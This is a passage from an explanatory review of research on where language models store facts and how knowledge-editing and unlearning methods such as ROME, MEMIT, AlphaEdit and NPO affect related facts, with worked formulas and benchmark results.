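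This may be partly because ROME works almost everywhere in the model, which leaves little variation to explain. But the finding also held when Hase and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. In every combination, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

The residual stream may explain this. Suppose layer 15 adds 6 to the score for "Paris". An edit at layer 5 that adds 20 to the score for "Tokyo" will change the answer, even if layer 15 still adds 6 to "Paris". Hase and colleagues suggest that edits at earlier or later layers can override stored information in this way.

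A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a fact was stored, and tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. Tracing may still be a valid way to find which activations carry the information. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the role of the name's last token, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* raises the problem more generally. It searches for the best possible edit at a given location and describes a case in which the edits look like strong evidence for a clearly wrong location.

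### Features as an alternative to neurons

Storage could also look diffuse because researchers are switching off the wrong units. If a model represents a fact as a pattern over many neurons, removing one neuron slightly damages several patterns. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover these patterns, which they call features. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared features with knowledge neurons in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

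In the smaller model, removing the features that were most active for a fact lowered the probability of the right answer by 85%, compared with 45% for knowledge neurons. Those features came from the residual stream, which holds a running total of the layers' outputs, so the result can't show which layer stored the fact. Features of the MLP activations are a fairer comparison with neurons, and removing those lowered the probability by 73%. Features were also easier to interpret. GPT-4o-mini's predictions of when each unit would be active had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.58 for MLP features and 0.18 for neurons.

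Chen and colleagues then tested whether features respond only to relevant facts. They chose five relations and gave the models sets of 2,591 facts, increasing the share with one of these relations from 0% to 100%. The matching features became more active as the share increased, while the neurons were active even at 0%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a closer match between features and facts. But the test grouped facts by relation, so a feature that responded to every fact with one of the five relations would also have passed. The result supports storage by relation at least as much as storage one fact at a time.

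Chen and colleagues also taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, and then tried to erase them by setting selected weights to zero. The models still answered roughly 60% to 70% of unrelated questions correctly when the researchers used features to choose the weights, compared with about 20% when they used neurons. So features isolate facts better than neurons do, but they aren't parts of the model in the way that neurons are. The researchers also consider their method of translating features back into weights far from ideal.

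### How the accounts fit together

Evidence for relation neurons isn't necessarily evidence against storage by entity. In the additive process that Chughtai and colleagues found, the entity supplies candidate attributes and the relation selects among them, and an answer stands out only if both support it. In the invented example of France's capital, a model without the relation can't distinguish Paris from the euro, and it would also fail to single out the capitals of other countries. A model without the entity can't distinguish Paris from Tokyo, and it would also fail to single out France's currency. So a single process can produce both the loss expected from storage by relation and the loss expected from storage by entity.

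This could also explain some other findings. A neuron that helps to produce "Paris" once both contributions have arrived would look like a neuron for a single fact in Dai and colleagues' search. And if France's vector supported Paris more strongly than it supported the euro, Paris would rank first even without the relation's contribution, which might be why common facts tended to survive in Llama-2. But none of these studies looked for entity cells and relation neurons in the same model, so the combination is still a hypothesis.

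The combination also leaves several results unexplained. If the neurons only selected capitals or countries, they shouldn't affect other relations, but they did, and in opposite directions in two models with the same training data. The combination also doesn't explain why linear methods failed on GPT-J's answers about chief executives. If the company's name supplied the candidates, a simple readout should find more of them. These facts may need a separate lookup for each company, which would be closer to storage one by one.

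Some answers, such as those from the attention head that links "iPod" directly to "Apple", seem to bypass the entity representation. Chen and colleagues also cite their own earlier work suggesting that differently worded questions about the same fact can activate different knowledge neurons, even though the entity and the relation are the same.

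## What changing one fact does to other facts about the same entity

In Wikidata, an editor can change the capital of France without changing its currency, because each is a separate statement. The dominant methods of editing a language model are less selective. They change an MLP layer's output at the entity's name, and later layers use the altered vector whatever the question is. Editing France's capital therefore also affects how the model recalls other facts about France, although it may still recall them correctly.

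### How ROME writes a new fact

ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues based on causal tracing, treats the second half of an MLP layer as a matrix W that turns keys into values. A key here is the list of all the neurons' activations, whereas in the toy layer at the start it was the pattern that triggers a single neuron. For "The capital of France is", the three toy neurons had activations of 2, 0 and 1, so ROME's key would be (2, 0, 1) and the value would be the layer's output, (7, 0, 1).

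Suppose a researcher wants the model to say that the capital of France is Lyon. ROME works in three steps:

1. It finds the key for France, k∗. The model reads "France" after each of 50 random snippets of text, and ROME averages the neurons' activations at the last token of the name.
2. It searches for a value, v∗, that makes "Lyon" as probable as possible when the layer writes it at that token and the prompt asks for the capital.
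3. It replaces W with a new matrix Ŵ that produces v∗ from k∗ and otherwise changes the layer's outputs as little as possible.

The relation affects only the second step. The key identifies France, not the capital of France.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗) (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

Here Wk∗ is the layer's old output for France, so v∗ − Wk∗ is the required change in that output. The matrix C records how strongly the neurons are active, separately and together, in a sample of Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying a row by a column means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

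To see what the edit does to any other key k, multiply both sides by k and subtract the old output, Wk:

change at k = (v∗ − Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The fraction is a single number for each key, and it is 1 for k∗. Every key therefore receives the same change, scaled by its own fraction, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing.

#### How much of the change other keys receive

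In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix, which has no effect, and k∗ = (1, 0). The fraction is then the first number in the other key.

| Key | Fraction of the change |
|---|---|
| France in the edited prompt, (1, 0) | 100% |
| France after slightly different words, (0.98, 0.20) | 98% |
| Another country, (0.10, 0.99) | 10% |

In a real layer, the keys of different entities overlap more than this because some neurons are active on almost any text, and C corrects for that. Suppose the first neuron is one of these, and the key for France is (3, 1, 0) and the key for Japan is (3, 0, 1). If C is the identity matrix, Japan receives 90% of the change. If C is diagonal, with 90 for the first neuron and 1 for each of the others, C⁻¹ divides the first neuron's contribution by 90, and Japan receives only 9%.

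C can't do the same for France's other facts. The relation comes after the name, so "France's capital is" and "France's currency is" produce the same key, and no choice of C can separate identical keys.

#### Why the other facts can survive

Changing an entity's representation affects an answer only if later layers use the changed part to produce that answer. If the layers that look up the currency did not use the direction that the edit changes, the model would still give the euro as France's currency.

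A small edit may leave the answers to other questions about the same entity unchanged, even if it affects their scores. In the invented example of France's capital and currency, Paris scored 5 for the capital and the euro scored 5 for the currency. Suppose Lyon starts with 3 for the capital, because all cities score higher on that question, and 0 for the currency. The table shows what happens if the edit raises Lyon's score for any question about France, with its currency score rising 98% as much as its capital score.

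| Increase for Lyon | Capital of France | Currency of France |
|---|---|---|
| None | Paris 5, Lyon 3 | Euro 5, Lyon 0 |
| 3 | Lyon 6, Paris 5 | Euro 5, Lyon 2.9 |
| 6 | Lyon 9, Paris 5 | Lyon 5.9, euro 5 |

An increase of 3 is enough to change the model's answer about the capital, but not its answer about the currency. An increase of 6 makes the model answer "Lyon" to both questions, although the score for "euro" hasn't changed.

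ROME tends to make large changes because its search rewards every further increase in the probability of the new answer. Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false edits. In the unedited GPT-J, the true answer was on average 7.2 percentage points more probable than the false one. After the edits, the false answer was 99.4 points more probable than the true one, so the new facts were much more probable than the old ones had been.

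ROME has one safeguard for other facts about the entity. While searching for v∗, it also penalises changes to the model's predictions after "France is a", which Meng and colleagues describe as controlling "essence drift". This should help the model keep treating France as a country, but the penalty doesn't measure changes to predictions about France's currency.

Meng and colleagues' main test of side effects checks other entities for which the old answer is correct, not other facts about the edited entity. GPT-J's score on this test fell only from 83.0% to 78.9% after editing. One of their sample texts shows what the test can miss. The unedited GPT-2 XL wrote that Pierre Curie often collaborated with his wife, Marie Curie. After an edit that changed his field from physics to medicine, it wrote that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. Meng and colleagues present this as a success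 because the text fits the new profession. But a change of profession needn't have ended his work with his wife, so the new collaborator can also count as damage to another fact about him.

### When a second edit overwrites the first

The shared key causes a more obvious problem when somebody edits two facts about one entity. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can change thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. It computes a separate value for each fact, then a matrix that fits all the key-value pairs as closely as possible. If somebody changes both John Smith's sport and his nationality, the two new values share one key, but the matrix can produce only one output for that key. The closest fit to both values is their average, which may express neither fact strongly enough. With 100 facts about him, each value makes up only a hundredth of the average.

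In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) tested this with 100 invented facts, either each about a different subject or all about John Smith. They also tried a modified method of the same name, which searches for one value that makes all of an entity's new facts probable. The table shows how many edits succeeded.

| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
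|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99% | 31% | 67% |

Fine-tuning one layer of GPT-J, a method that doesn't assign a fixed key to each subject, succeeded about as often when all the facts were about John Smith (52%) as when they were about many subjects (47%), so the John Smith facts weren't simply harder to learn. In a separate test on a smaller Qwen model, MEMIT's success also fell as the keys in a batch got closer together.

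MEMIT-Merge's results show that a single vector at a name can supply answers to dozens of different questions, as expected if models recall facts about an entity from its name. But between 29% and 49% of the edits still failed. In smaller batches, MEMIT-Merge's success rate stayed above 90%, while MEMIT's was about 50%.

Successive edits can also interfere with one another. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, built the S2RKE benchmark to test this, because CounterFact averages only 1.1 facts per subject. S2RKE covers 4,503 subjects, averaging 4.9 facts each. They compared six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2 7B. ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject. The other three methods were less effective overall, and whether the edits shared a subject made little difference to them.

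Duan and colleagues investigated which edits were failing by running sequences in which the first and last edits concerned either the same entity or different ones. The first edit scored much lower when both concerned the same entity, so later edits were interfering with earlier ones. In GPT-J, the two keys for a shared subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, meaning they pointed in almost the same direction. This fits the derivation, although cosine similarity leaves out C and so isn't the fraction in ROME's formula.

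This evidence all concerns facts that an editing method had just written. It doesn't show that an edit damages facts the model learned in training, which may be harder to displace. ROME writes a new fact into one layer, at the same key that the next edit will change. Other layers and attention heads may contribute to a fact learned in training, and they would continue to do so after the edit. To find out whether edits damage those facts, researchers have to test attributes that nobody has edited.

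### When the new answer intrudes on other questions

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) asked such questions in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*. For example, after changing Microsoft's founder from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs, they asked the model when Microsoft was founded. The correct answer should stay the same, and "Steve Jobs" should be very improbable. They also asked who founded Amazon, which keeps the relation but changes the entity. The table shows the average probabilities in GPT-J.

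| | Same entity: new answer | Same entity: correct answer | Other entities: new answer | Other entities: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.6% | 7.0% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| After ROME | 54.2% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 8.4% |
| After MEMIT | 33.5% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| After MEND | 12.1% | 6.8% | 13.3% | 8.4% |

After a ROME edit, the model also gave the new answer to unrelated questions about the same entity, as in the last row of the Lyon example. The researchers call this "editing overfit". The correct answer was more probable than the new one for 80% of these questions before the edits, but for only 7% afterwards. Other entities were hardly affected. Editing overfit also occurred in GPT-2 XL, where ROME raised the new answer's probability from 0.5% to 35.4%.

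Unlike ROME and MEMIT, MEND doesn't write to a key for the subject. It trains a second network to convert the results of fine-tuning into a change of weights. After a MEND edit, the new answer wrongly appeared about as often on other questions about the same entity as on questions with the same relation. So the bias towards the edited entity comes from where ROME and MEMIT write, not from editing in general. However, MEND's edits carried over to a rewording of the question only 54% of the time, compared with 99% for ROME.

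These figures don't show whether the original facts were erased or another answer just became more probable. After the ROME edit, the new answer had 54.2% of the probability, leaving 45.8% for all others. If those had shrunk in proportion, the correct answer would have fallen from 7.0% to about 3.2%, but it fell to 1.8%. By this rough estimate, which uses averages over many questions, the new answer accounts for most of the drop but not all of it. Many of these facts may also have been weak in GPT-J before the edit, since the correct answer started at only 7.0%.

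Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later found the same weakness in a newer model, Llama 3 8B, in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*. They made 1,000 edits with each of four methods, including ROME and AlphaEdit, and after each edit tested one other fact about the same entity and one unrelated fact. The edits damaged facts about the same entity more than unrelated facts. The unrelated facts had a different subject, relation and object, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the entity. The questions about Microsoft and Amazon isolate it better because only the subject changes.

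#### Making edits less forceful

If the strength of the new answer is part of the problem, a gentler edit should help. Zhang, Ye and colleagues varied the maximum size of the weight changes in fine-tuning. Larger changes made the model better at giving the new answer to reworded questions, but also more likely to give it wrongly to other questions. Training MEMIT on several wordings of the new fact made this problem worse. Adding other facts about the same entity to the training data reduced it.

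They also developed a method that makes an edited model behave like an unedited one that has the new fact in its prompt. They first run the unedited GPT-J on "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs", followed by the question. They then search for a value that gives the edited model a similar vector at "Microsoft" and similar output probabilities without that sentence. Combined with ROME, this lowered the new answer's probability on other questions about the entity from 54.2% to 10.2%. The correct answer's probability recovered to 3.5%, half its original level. The edits still carried over to 96% of reworded questions. Much of the damage therefore comes from the value ROME chooses rather than from writing it at the entity's name.

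Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tried to protect the other facts more directly by training a small network to split an entity's vector into two parts, one related to the fact being edited and one for everything else. Their method, DiKE, then edits the first part while changing the second as little as possible. They report that it preserved other facts about the entity much better than existing methods in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. This result doesn't show that the models already stored each fact separately, because the network receives the relation as well as the entity and is trained to separate the two parts.

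### What AlphaEdit can protect

ROME and MEMIT keep changes at other keys small, but rarely reduce them to zero. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter method. It collects the keys for 100,000 triples from Wikipedia and looks for directions in which these keys have no component. It then removes all other directions from the edit, so the edit changes nothing at any collected key.

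For a single edit, their solution implies much the same formula as ROME's, with P in place of C⁻¹. Compared with the change at k∗, another key k receives this fraction:

(k∗ᵀPk) / (k∗ᵀPk∗)

In the first worked example, suppose the other country's key, (0.10, 0.99), is the only one to protect. The direction at right angles to it is (0.99, −0.10), and the edit can respond only to a key's component in that direction. For France's key, (1, 0), this component is 0.99. For the other country's key, it is 0.99 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.99 = 0, so that key receives none of the change instead of 10%. For the second France key, (0.98, 0.20), it is about 0.95, so that key still receives 96% of the change instead of 98%.

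Adding France's own key to the protected set would prevent any change at that key, including the edit to its capital. AlphaEdit can therefore use keys to protect other entities, whose keys are different, but not to protect one fact about France from an edit to another.

Even facts about other entities are only partly protected. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, 98.9% of the edits made with Fang and colleagues' method had succeeded, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. The method's score for related entities was 67.9%, better than MEMIT's 51.6% but well below the unedited model's 89.5%. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and in practice the method also lets edits use directions in which those keys are weak but not exactly zero.

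The protection also weakens as edits accumulate. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, nearly reproduced the results for the original models, with a score of 69.0% for related entities in Llama 3 8B. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000. The method worked less consistently on newer models. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, 91.7% of edits succeeded, and the score for related entities fell from 85.1% to 60.0%. None of these scores measures the effect on other facts about the edited entities.

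### Forgetting one fact and keeping the rest

Unlearning raises the same problem, but it removes a fact instead of replacing it. Researchers might want to make a model lose the fact that Einstein won the Nobel Prize but keep his birthplace. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) presents a benchmark to test this, built from Wikidata triples. Each fact to retain has the same subject as a fact to forget, but a different kind of relation. Its object must also be more than three links away from the other fact's object in the knowledge base, to make it hard to infer one fact from the other.

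They tested two editing methods, AlphaEdit and WISE, alongside methods made for unlearning. One of the unlearning methods, negative preference optimisation (NPO), trains the model to give the original answer a lower probability. Its updates shrink as that probability falls below its starting point, which should limit unnecessary changes. Another of these, their own method NEDS, combines NPO with training on up to ten related facts as anchors.

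The table shows scores for direct questions about the forgotten facts and for questions about the retained ones. The score for retained facts is ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the words of the model's answer match those of the reference answer. The score for forgotten facts is 1 minus ROUGE-L, so higher is better in every column.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: forgotten | Llama-3-8B: retained | Mistral-7B: forgotten | Mistral-7B: retained |
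|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.074 | 0.728 | 0.253 | 0.653 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.487 | 0.514 | 0.831 | 0.369 |
| WISE | 0.324 | 0.591 | 0.758 | 0.222 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.938 | 0.992 | 0.717 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.698 | 1.000 | 0.839 |

Both editing methods lowered the score for retained facts in both models, and AlphaEdit did so in Llama while removing only about half of the target facts. We would expect this if AlphaEdit's guarantee doesn't extend to facts that share a subject.

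The rise with NPO is harder to explain, because training a model to forget Einstein's prize shouldn't teach it where he was born. Dahal and colleagues had kept only questions that the original models answered correctly, yet Llama's ROUGE-L score on the retained facts started at 0.728. Some correct answers therefore probably lost points for their wording. If NPO made the answers shorter or closer to the reference wording, the score could rise without any gain in knowledge. In support of this, Llama's average probability for the correct retained answers fell slightly after NPO, from 0.916 to 0.904. Three other fine-tuning methods also raised Llama's score for retained facts, which suggests a change in how the model answers.

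Wording could also account for some of the losses. The Llama model edited with AlphaEdit had a refusal rate of 22.5%, and a refusal scores badly even if the model still holds the fact. Dahal and colleagues report only one refusal rate for each method, so it is unclear how many refusals involved facts the model still held.

The benchmark is also small, with only 122 questions about retained facts and 130 fill-in-the-blank prompts. With 122 questions, a score near 0.5 has a margin of error of up to about 0.09 either way. Llama's score falls by 0.214 with AlphaEdit, which is well outside this margin, but its fall of 0.137 with WISE is less certain. Its score on the fill-in-the-blank prompts also drops, from 0.673 to 0.507 with AlphaEdit and to 0.519 with WISE.

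A more basic limitation is that all the retained facts share a subject with a forgotten one. Without a matching set of facts about other entities, the scores can't show whether AlphaEdit damaged the model's knowledge of those entities in particular or the model in general. Dahal and colleagues do make a partial comparison within the retained set, based on how similar the model's representation of each retained question was to its representations of the questions about forgotten facts. After unlearning, correct answers had an average probability of 0.75 in the most similar quarter and 0.85 in the least similar quarter. This fits the idea that damage spreads to nearby representations, but they don't report whether the two quarters had equal averages before unlearning.

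Protecting an entity's facts may not require training on closely related ones. When Dahal and colleagues replaced 80% of NEDS's anchors with random entities from distant parts of the knowledge base, the score for retained facts rose only slightly, from 0.882 to 0.894.

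## What changing one fact does to connected entities

If someone edits a model to place Rome in France instead of Italy, the model should also place the Colosseum in France, because it is in Rome, but the date of Rome's founding should stay the same. It is a propagation failure if the edited model still places the Colosseum in Italy, and collateral damage if it changes the founding date or moves Milan to France as well.

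Many edits have no agreed set of consequences for other facts. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an edit that makes Reggie Miller the NBA's most valuable player of 1998 instead of Michael Jordan. It isn't clear whether the edit should also change the fact that Jordan's team reached the finals.

Even the clear consequences of an edit are hard to produce with methods such as ROME, which attach the new fact to its subject's name. If an edit changes the country Rome is in, the Colosseum's country should change too. But the question "Which country is the Colosseum in?" doesn't contain the word "Rome", so the edit can affect the answer only if the model retrieves Rome while processing the question. A model that learned the Colosseum's country as a separate fact can answer without retrieving Rome.

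### Six tests for one edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests facts within two links of the edited fact. The paper's main example adds Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince.

| Criterion | Question | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Now includes Prince |
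| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which other siblings does Prince have? | Still includes Tyka Nelson |
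| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No change |

The last row shows that the consequences can be debatable. Cohen and colleagues treat Prince's mother as unaffected, but they also describe a rule that siblings share a mother. Under that rule, Nicholas Carminowe's mother would also be Prince's.

The benchmark covers 54 relations and has 2,000 edits based on recent changes to Wikidata, 1,000 false edits to random facts and 1,000 false edits to facts about popular entities. (The abstract gives a total of 5,000, but these subsets add up to 4,000.) Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average, depending on the subset. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions for which the model already had the necessary facts, so the scores measure what follows from a successful edit.

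The table shows the average accuracy of three editing methods on GPT-2 XL. It leaves out aliasing and preservation.

| Criterion | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
| Compositionality I | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
| Compositionality II | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Relation specificity | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

The bottom row measures damage to facts that the edits should have left unchanged. GPT-2 XL had answered all of these questions correctly before the edits, so on average it lost more than 60% of those correct answers. The other rows measure propagation, which failed about as often. MEND did best at logical generalisation and much worse at combining facts, so a method's score on one kind of consequence doesn't reliably predict its score on another.

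Across all models and subsets, the editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. Subject aliasing raised those averages, since its accuracy never fell below 86.8%. This is partly because the filtering excludes aliases that the model couldn't connect to the fact in the first place.

Edits to popular entities did worse on one measure, logical generalisation. With ROME, GPT-J scored 53.8% for random facts but only 5.5% for facts about popular entities. Cohen and colleagues suggest that more facts depend on a popular entity, so an edit to one has more consequences.

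When an edited model got a question wrong, it usually didn't give the old answer. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model gave the original answer in 20.5% of cases, a response like "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong or unrelated answer in the remaining 34.5%. The sample appears to include questions whose original answer was still correct, which lowers the first figure. Even so, many of these edits disturbed connected facts without updating them.

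### Putting the new fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues got the best results in the benchmark without changing any weights, by placing the new fact before the question in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On average, this method beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points in LLaMA. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which they could test only in this way, averaged 78% to 90% across the three subsets.

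One likely reason is that attention can combine a fact in the prompt with whichever entity the question mentions, as it does when a model reverses a fact in its prompt. The weights also don't change, which should protect unrelated facts. But somebody has to supply the right statement with every question, and the method is weak at logical generalisation, where GPT-3 scored between 31% and 69%. GPT-3 declined to answer 49% of a sample of these questions.

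The comparison with ROME is also not quite exact, because each method was scored only on the edits it made successfully. A 29-point gap is probably too large for this alone to explain.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) that newer editing methods typically got over 90% of direct edits right, but still struggled to get more than half of the ripple effects right, even on the simplest task in RippleEdits. That can't be true of aliases, given the scores above, but it agrees with the results for logical generalisation and for combining facts.

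### Facts with similar gradients

Qin and colleagues looked for a way to predict which consequences would follow from an edit. Their measure, GradSim, uses gradients. The gradient of a fact's probability is a list with one number for each weight in the model, showing how much the probability would change if that weight rose slightly. For an original fact x and a related fact y, each with a question q and an answer a:

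GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient is (3, 4) for "DiCaprio is a citizen of the United States", (4, 3) for "DiCaprio speaks English" and (4, −3) for his date of birth. The GradSim is then (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 for citizenship and language, and (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0 for citizenship and date of birth. A small step along the citizenship gradient would therefore also change the probability of "English", but not that of his date of birth.

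Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B, using ROME and MEMIT to make the edits. Edits were more likely to carry over to consequences with a higher GradSim, with a correlation of up to 0.85. They found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same. GradSim therefore helps explain why edits spread unevenly, but not which unrelated facts they damage.

The correlation may also look stronger than it is. The results formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either one.

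The formula is also limited because it uses the original answers. If an edit makes DiCaprio Syrian, a high GradSim suggests that "English" will become less probable along with "United States", but not that "Arabic" will become more probable, which is the change the edit should cause.

Gradients can also be similar for facts that shouldn't change together. After the edit, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar. Asked which language he speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" again, much as they had answered "Steve Jobs" to other questions about Microsoft. The answer "Syria" had a much higher GradSim with the edited fact than the answer "Arabic" did. In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, edits in one language carried over poorly to the other, and GradSim between the languages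 was mostly near zero.

Qin and colleagues summarise all three failures as cases of low gradient similarity (GradSim), but the negation failure occurs when GradSim is high. They also caution that they have shown a correlation, not that similar gradients cause a change to spread. Testing for a cause would require altering the GradSim between two facts and checking whether this changed how editing one affected the other.

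### Distorting the arrangement of entities

Nishi and colleagues propose a different explanation for collateral damage. Models often arrange related entities in a regular pattern. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the vectors for the twelve months form a ring. An edit that moves one entity within such a pattern may distort the positions of the others, an effect the researchers call representation shattering.

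To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 2,048 invented entities. They arranged the entities in three separate circular orders, each with eight relations, such as "the neighbour two steps clockwise". The model learned these facts from random walks along the links. It recalled 94% to 99% of the facts it had seen, and did nearly as well on facts it could only infer by reversing a relation. The model's vectors at the position of the relation, after the entity's name, formed a ring.

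They then used editing methods to give an entity a false neighbour. The distance of an edit is the number of steps between the true neighbour and the false one. To measure distortion, they calculated the distances between the vectors of all pairs of entities, before the edit (D) and after it (D∗):

R = ‖D∗ − D‖ / ‖D‖

The bars mean squaring all the numbers, adding them up and taking the square root. Suppose the distances between three entities are 2, 2 and 1, and an edit changes the last distance to 4. The differences are 0, 0 and 3, so R = 3/3 = 1. R would also be 1 if all three distances doubled, which would leave the shape the same, so R measures expansion as well as changes of shape.

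The table shows what happened in circular orders that the edits did not involve.

| Distance of the edit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME: fall in accuracy (points) | 1.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| ROME: distortion (R) | 1.8 | 21.9 | 26.5 | 28.7 |
| PMET: fall in accuracy (points) | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 52.7 |
| PMET: distortion (R) | 1.8 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Editing an entity one step away did little harm, but editing one two steps away destroyed much of the model's knowledge. With ROME, distortion kept rising with distance, whereas with PMET it levelled off after two steps even though accuracy continued to fall. AlphaEdit was also destructive, with accuracy falling by 66.1 points at a distance of four steps.

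Editing also damaged unconnected facts. With ROME, accuracy fell as much in the uninvolved orders as in the edited one. The model was tiny, with only 24 numbers in each vector to represent 2,048 entities, so there was little room to change one entity without affecting others. A larger model should have more room.

Nishi and colleagues therefore ran checks on ordinary language models. In Llama 3 8B, they used MEMIT to change facts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of September", making the answer one, two or three months too early. Larger changes distorted the ring of months more and lowered scores on MMLU-Redux, a general reasoning benchmark. The ring in Mamba 2.8B, a model with a different architecture, behaved similarly. However, each test included 36 edits, three for every month, so the distorted ring isn't evidence of damage to unedited entities.

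A test of cities in GPT-2 XL addresses this better. After a single edit that moved Paris to Spain, the vectors for other cities and countries drew closer together. Moving Paris to the United Kingdom, which was further from France in the model's arrangement, distorted them more. Across 25 cities, an edit to the furthest country caused on average about 15% more distortion than an edit to the nearest. This effect is much smaller than in the invented graph, and Nishi and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. They consider their experiments compelling evidence, but not proof, that distortion causes the loss of accuracy.

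### Why connected facts are harder to remove

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) contrasts unlearning a fact with editing one. After an edit, researchers follow the changed fact forwards to its consequences, but to remove a fact thoroughly, they have to trace it back to the facts that support it.

Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, examined how connections affect the removal of facts. They invented contracts between companies with random names, or between companies and employees, and trained models on 20 questions about each contract. Then they tried to make the models forget one contract. Company A had signed eight contracts, company B seven and company C one, so the contract between A and B was more connected than the one between A and C.

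They combined two results into a deviation score. Both use ROUGE-1, which, like ROUGE-L, scores the overlap in wording with the correct answer from 0 to 1:

deviation = 100 × √(forgotten² + (1 − retained)²)

A perfect result is 0, which means the model has lost all of the target contract and kept all of the others. The table shows results for Llama-2 7B with two methods. Gradient difference makes the correct answers about the target less likely while training on the facts to keep. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know".

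| Method | Contract to forget | Forgotten (lower is better) | Retained (higher is better) | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | A and B | 0.654 | 0.944 | 65.6 |
| Gradient difference | A and C | 0.283 | 0.920 | 29.4 |
| DPO | A and B | 0.300 | 0.902 | 31.6 |
| DPO | A and C | 0.242 | 0.933 | 25.1 |

The more connected contract had the worse score in 14 of 15 combinations of model and method. With gradient difference, the whole gap came from the contract the model was supposed to forget, and the retained contracts did slightly better. So connections made the target harder to remove but did not make its removal more harmful to the retained contracts.

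A second dataset, with three groups of ten companies, gave a similar result. Gradient ascent only makes the target answers less likely. In Llama-2, its deviation score rose from 43.0 in the group with 9 contracts to 57.6 in the group with 45. Retained contracts scored above 0.99 in both of these groups. DPO's deviation score hardly changed.

Qiu and colleagues also replaced one invented company with either Goldman Sachs or William Shakespeare, to see whether connections from the original training data matter. The contracts were still invented, and those involving Goldman Sachs were harder to remove in 12 of 15 comparisons. This is weak evidence, because the test covers only two names and uses the number of web search results to estimate how connected each one is.

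Forgetting one fact damaged unconnected facts of the same type more than those of a different type. After Llama-2 was trained by gradient ascent to forget a sales contract, it scored 0.772 on an unconnected sales contract and 0.955 on an unconnected employment contract. When it was trained to forget an employment contract instead, the scores were 0.950 for sales and 0.744 for employment. This pattern is consistent with the model storing or retrieving facts partly by relation.

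### When the remaining facts imply the missing one

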